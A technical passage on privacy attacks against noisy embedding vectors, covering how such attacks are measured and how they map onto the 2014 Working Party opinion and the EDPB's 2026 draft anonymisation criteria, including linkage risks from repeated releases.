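In *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several attacks on text vectors with the same kind of noise. In their system, a customer wants to search a company's private documents without revealing the question. The customer's computer turns the question into a vector, adds noise and keeps only the sign of each number. The resulting 256-bit code is the release, and the company that receives it is the attacker. The company uses the code to choose up to 3,000 candidate documents,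 and encryption hides which of them the customer opens.

They tried two ways of rebuilding the question and one way of inferring facts about it:

- A language model proposes questions, computes their codes and refines the ones whose codes are closest to the target.
- A decoder, trained on pairs of texts and codes, writes the question in one pass.
- A classifier predicts the topic, the sentiment or the author.

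Hua and colleagues report that the noisy code substantially reduces both reconstruction and inference compared with the original vectors, but the guaranteed protection weakens as two questions' vectors become less alike. In the simplest case, every number in the vector is 1 or −1 before the noise is added. If the vectors of two questions differ in *m* of the 256 positions, no code is more than e^(*ε*√*m*) times as probable for one question as for the other. With an *ε* of 1, that factor is 2.7 for one position, 7.4 for four and about 3,000 for 64. The noise can therefore hide a detail that changes a few positions while leaving the general topic recognisable. Hua and colleagues intend this, because questions on different topics must retrieve different documents.

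In one example, the question was who made the poppies at the Tower of London. The company could see that the three documents closest to the noisy code were about the garden at 10 Downing Street, paper poppies on Anzac Day and the building of the Eiffel Tower. The document with the answer ranked 1,439th. A tester who measured exact reconstruction could well record a complete failure to recover the question, although the company could guess that it involved London, poppies or a tower.

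The attacks and the formal guarantee also support different conclusions. Hua and colleagues call the guarantee stringent, but *ε* is 64 in the poppy example and 16 in one of their comparisons. At *ε* = 16, the guarantee allows a code to be nearly nine million times as probable for one question as for another that differs in a single position. A guarantee this loose rules out almost nothing, so evidence of protection has to come from the attacks.

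*ε* also doesn't rank releases by how much they reveal. Hua and colleagues compared two kinds of noise with *ε* at 16 and the same small allowance for failure. The first flips bits at random and has to flip 46.1% of them to meet the guarantee, close to the 50% that would leave only noise. Search results from that code scored 0.03, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The second adds Gaussian noise before taking the signs, and its search results scored 0.54. The second code clearly carries much more information about the question, although both have the same formal guarantee.

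### What European guidance requires

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, so an organisation that wants to share vectors freely has a reason to show that they qualify. The older guidance is the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). The Working Party was an advisory body of data protection authorities, and the EDPB has since taken its place. It adopted the opinion on 10 April 2014 and described three risks:

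- Singling out means isolating records that identify an individual.
- Linkability means being able to link two records about the same person or group, in one database or in two.
- Inference means deducing an attribute from other attributes "with significant probability".

One of the Working Party's example tables passes its singling-out criterion but fails its inference criterion. The table gives only each patient's year of birth, sex, start of postcode and diagnosis, and every patient shares the first three with someone else, so nobody can single out a row. But both men born in 1964 had a heart attack, so anyone who knows that a particular man born that year is in the table can infer his diagnosis. With added noise, according to the Working Party, records can still be singled out, but linking and inference may no longer work.

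The EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on 7 July 2026 and opened them for public consultation. *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, gives 30 October 2026 as the closing date. The final version will replace the 2014 opinion, according to *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) by the law firm Sidley. The text may still change before it is final.

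The three criteria look similar in both documents, but the draft treats inference differently. The 2014 definition counts an inference whether it draws on the person's own record or on patterns in the population, while the draft counts only inferences that rely on the person's record. If it is unclear where an inference comes from, the EDPB suggests producing the release again without that person and checking whether the inference still works, which is the left-out baseline. A tester of the warfarin formula would look at the attack's full accuracy under the 2014 definition, but under the 2026 draft only the 3 points by which it exceeds the accuracy on left-out patients would count.

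The documents also differ on who the attacker is. The Working Party wrote that records of individual events remain personal data for everyone as long as anyone still has the originals. On that view, a hospital that keeps its radiographs could hardly publish anonymous vectors. The EDPB, following a ruling of the EU's highest court, assesses the data from the perspective of each party that may receive it. The same vectors can then be anonymous for a research institute with no other information and personal for the hospital. If the hospital posts them online, anyone could receive them, including other clinics that treated the same patients.

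### Which test bears on which criterion

| Draft criterion | When a release meets it | Relevant measures |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No unique combination of values relates to a single person | Share of records that are unique |
| No Linkage | Nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset | Matching rate, linkability score |
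| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about a person | Attribute and membership attacks, compared with a left-out baseline |

Vectors almost always fail the first criterion, because two patients will practically never have the same 768 numbers. The EDPB's draft then asks for further analysis of whether anyone can use the isolated record, perhaps with linked data, to distinguish the person, so the matching test matters most for vectors. The EDPB considers linkage unlikely for information that varies over time and appears nowhere else, such as a passing physiological state. Brain anatomy, by contrast, is stable enough that DINO-ViT's vectors matched 82% of OASIS-2 scans to another scan of the same person taken at least a year apart.

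The No Inference criterion, as the EDPB defines it, has no exception for an authorised task. The Dunedin vectors are meant to let recipients infer from a patient's record whether the patient has a collapsed lung. If a recipient can tell who the patient is, that inference is specific and relies on the record, just like an inference about a chest tube. A conditional attack measures only what radiograph vectors reveal beyond the diagnosis, so it helps in choosing a protection but does not test this criterion. Site prediction has no criterion of its own, but it matters under No Inference when the site reveals something about the patient, as a cancer centre does.

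Neither document sets a passing score for these criteria. The Working Party wrote that in most cases it could not recommend minimum parameters. The EDPB requires the likelihood of identification to be "insignificant in reality" and an inference to succeed with "sufficiently high confidence", but gives no number for either.

The EDPB is more specific about what to measure than about what threshold to apply. It treats a dataset as anonymous only if identification is unlikely for every person in it. An attack can count as successful if it works on just one person, provided the attacker knows when it has worked. In one of the draft's examples, somebody infers the salaries of a large workforce and gets one right but cannot tell which. The EDPB does not consider that a violation. An average accuracy or AUROC therefore cannot show that a release passes, because it does not distinguish 20 certain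 guesses from a slight edge on 1,000 people.

The matching rate has the same weakness. The 13.9% for SAM-Med3D on OASIS-2 would be harmless if the attacker could not tell which matches were correct. Each same-person pair can add at most its own share to the linkability score, so a score of 0.26 means that at least 26% of these pairs are similar enough for "same person" to be the more probable answer, at the assumed frequency of matches. An attacker may therefore be able to recognise some of the correct matches.

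Scores designed by researchers can also be more lenient than the guidance. Francis tolerates a precise attack on one person in 1,000 because few attackers would bother. The EDPB cautions against relying on attackers' lack of motivation, although it lets testers weigh the cost of an attack against the value of the result. Under its guidance, exposing that one person would probably be enough for the release to fail.

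### Side information and repeated releases

Every score depends on how much side information the attacker is assumed to have, and a little more can change the result. A test that tries only one amount can't show how sharply the result changes. The Working Party cites research on 15 months of phone locations from 1.5 million people, in which two known locations singled out more than half of the people and four singled out 95%. In the Netflix data, two ratings with approximate dates singled out 68% of records, compared with 99% for eight ratings.

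The side information may also be unrelated to the vector. In the system of Hua and colleagues, the company sees the customer's account, the time of each search and the length of the messages. An attack that uses only the code ignores all of this. Side information can also grow after the test, for instance when another organisation's records leak. The EDPB therefore recommends a safety margin and, where possible, periodic reassessment.

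Releasing more scans of the same people also raises the risk. MIRIAD has more scans per person than OASIS-2, so Bajar and colleagues repeated its matching test with only two to five scans of each person. Correct matches with SAM-Med3D's vectors fell from 77.5% to 59.1% because the attacker had fewer chances of a close match. The linkability score hardly changed, from 0.511 to 0.508, because it describes a typical pair of scans, not a search through many. A hospital that tracked only linkability would not notice this risk rising as it published more scans of the same patients.

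Releases protected by noise need a running total of privacy loss. The Article 29 Working Party lists treating each query independently as a typical failure of differential privacy, since an attacker can ask many related questions until the noise no longer hides the answer. Each different question weakens the guarantee in Hua and colleagues' system, just as each new vector of a patient does. If a customer repeats a question exactly, the computer sends the same noisy code again, which reveals nothing more about the wording, though the company can probably tell that the customer repeated the question. The customer's side limits the number of fresh codes.

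Publishing the same records more than once can completely defeat an eraser. Suppose a hospital refits its eraser whenever it adds patients, then publishes the whole collection again. In an invented example, a patient's vector is (3, 5), and the first number is the tube signal. The first eraser removes that signal, so the hospital publishes (0, 5). The second eraser, fitted on more patients, estimates that the tube signal also raises the second number by a tenth of its size and corrects for this, so the hospital publishes (0, 4.7). An attacker who subtracts the second version from the first gets 0.3 in the second position, which is a tenth of the tube signal that both erasers removed.

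Each release could pass a linear test on its own. To catch the problem, the tester has to pair each patient's vectors across the two releases and train the attacker on the pairs. Pairing is easy because a patient's two vectors are nearly identical.
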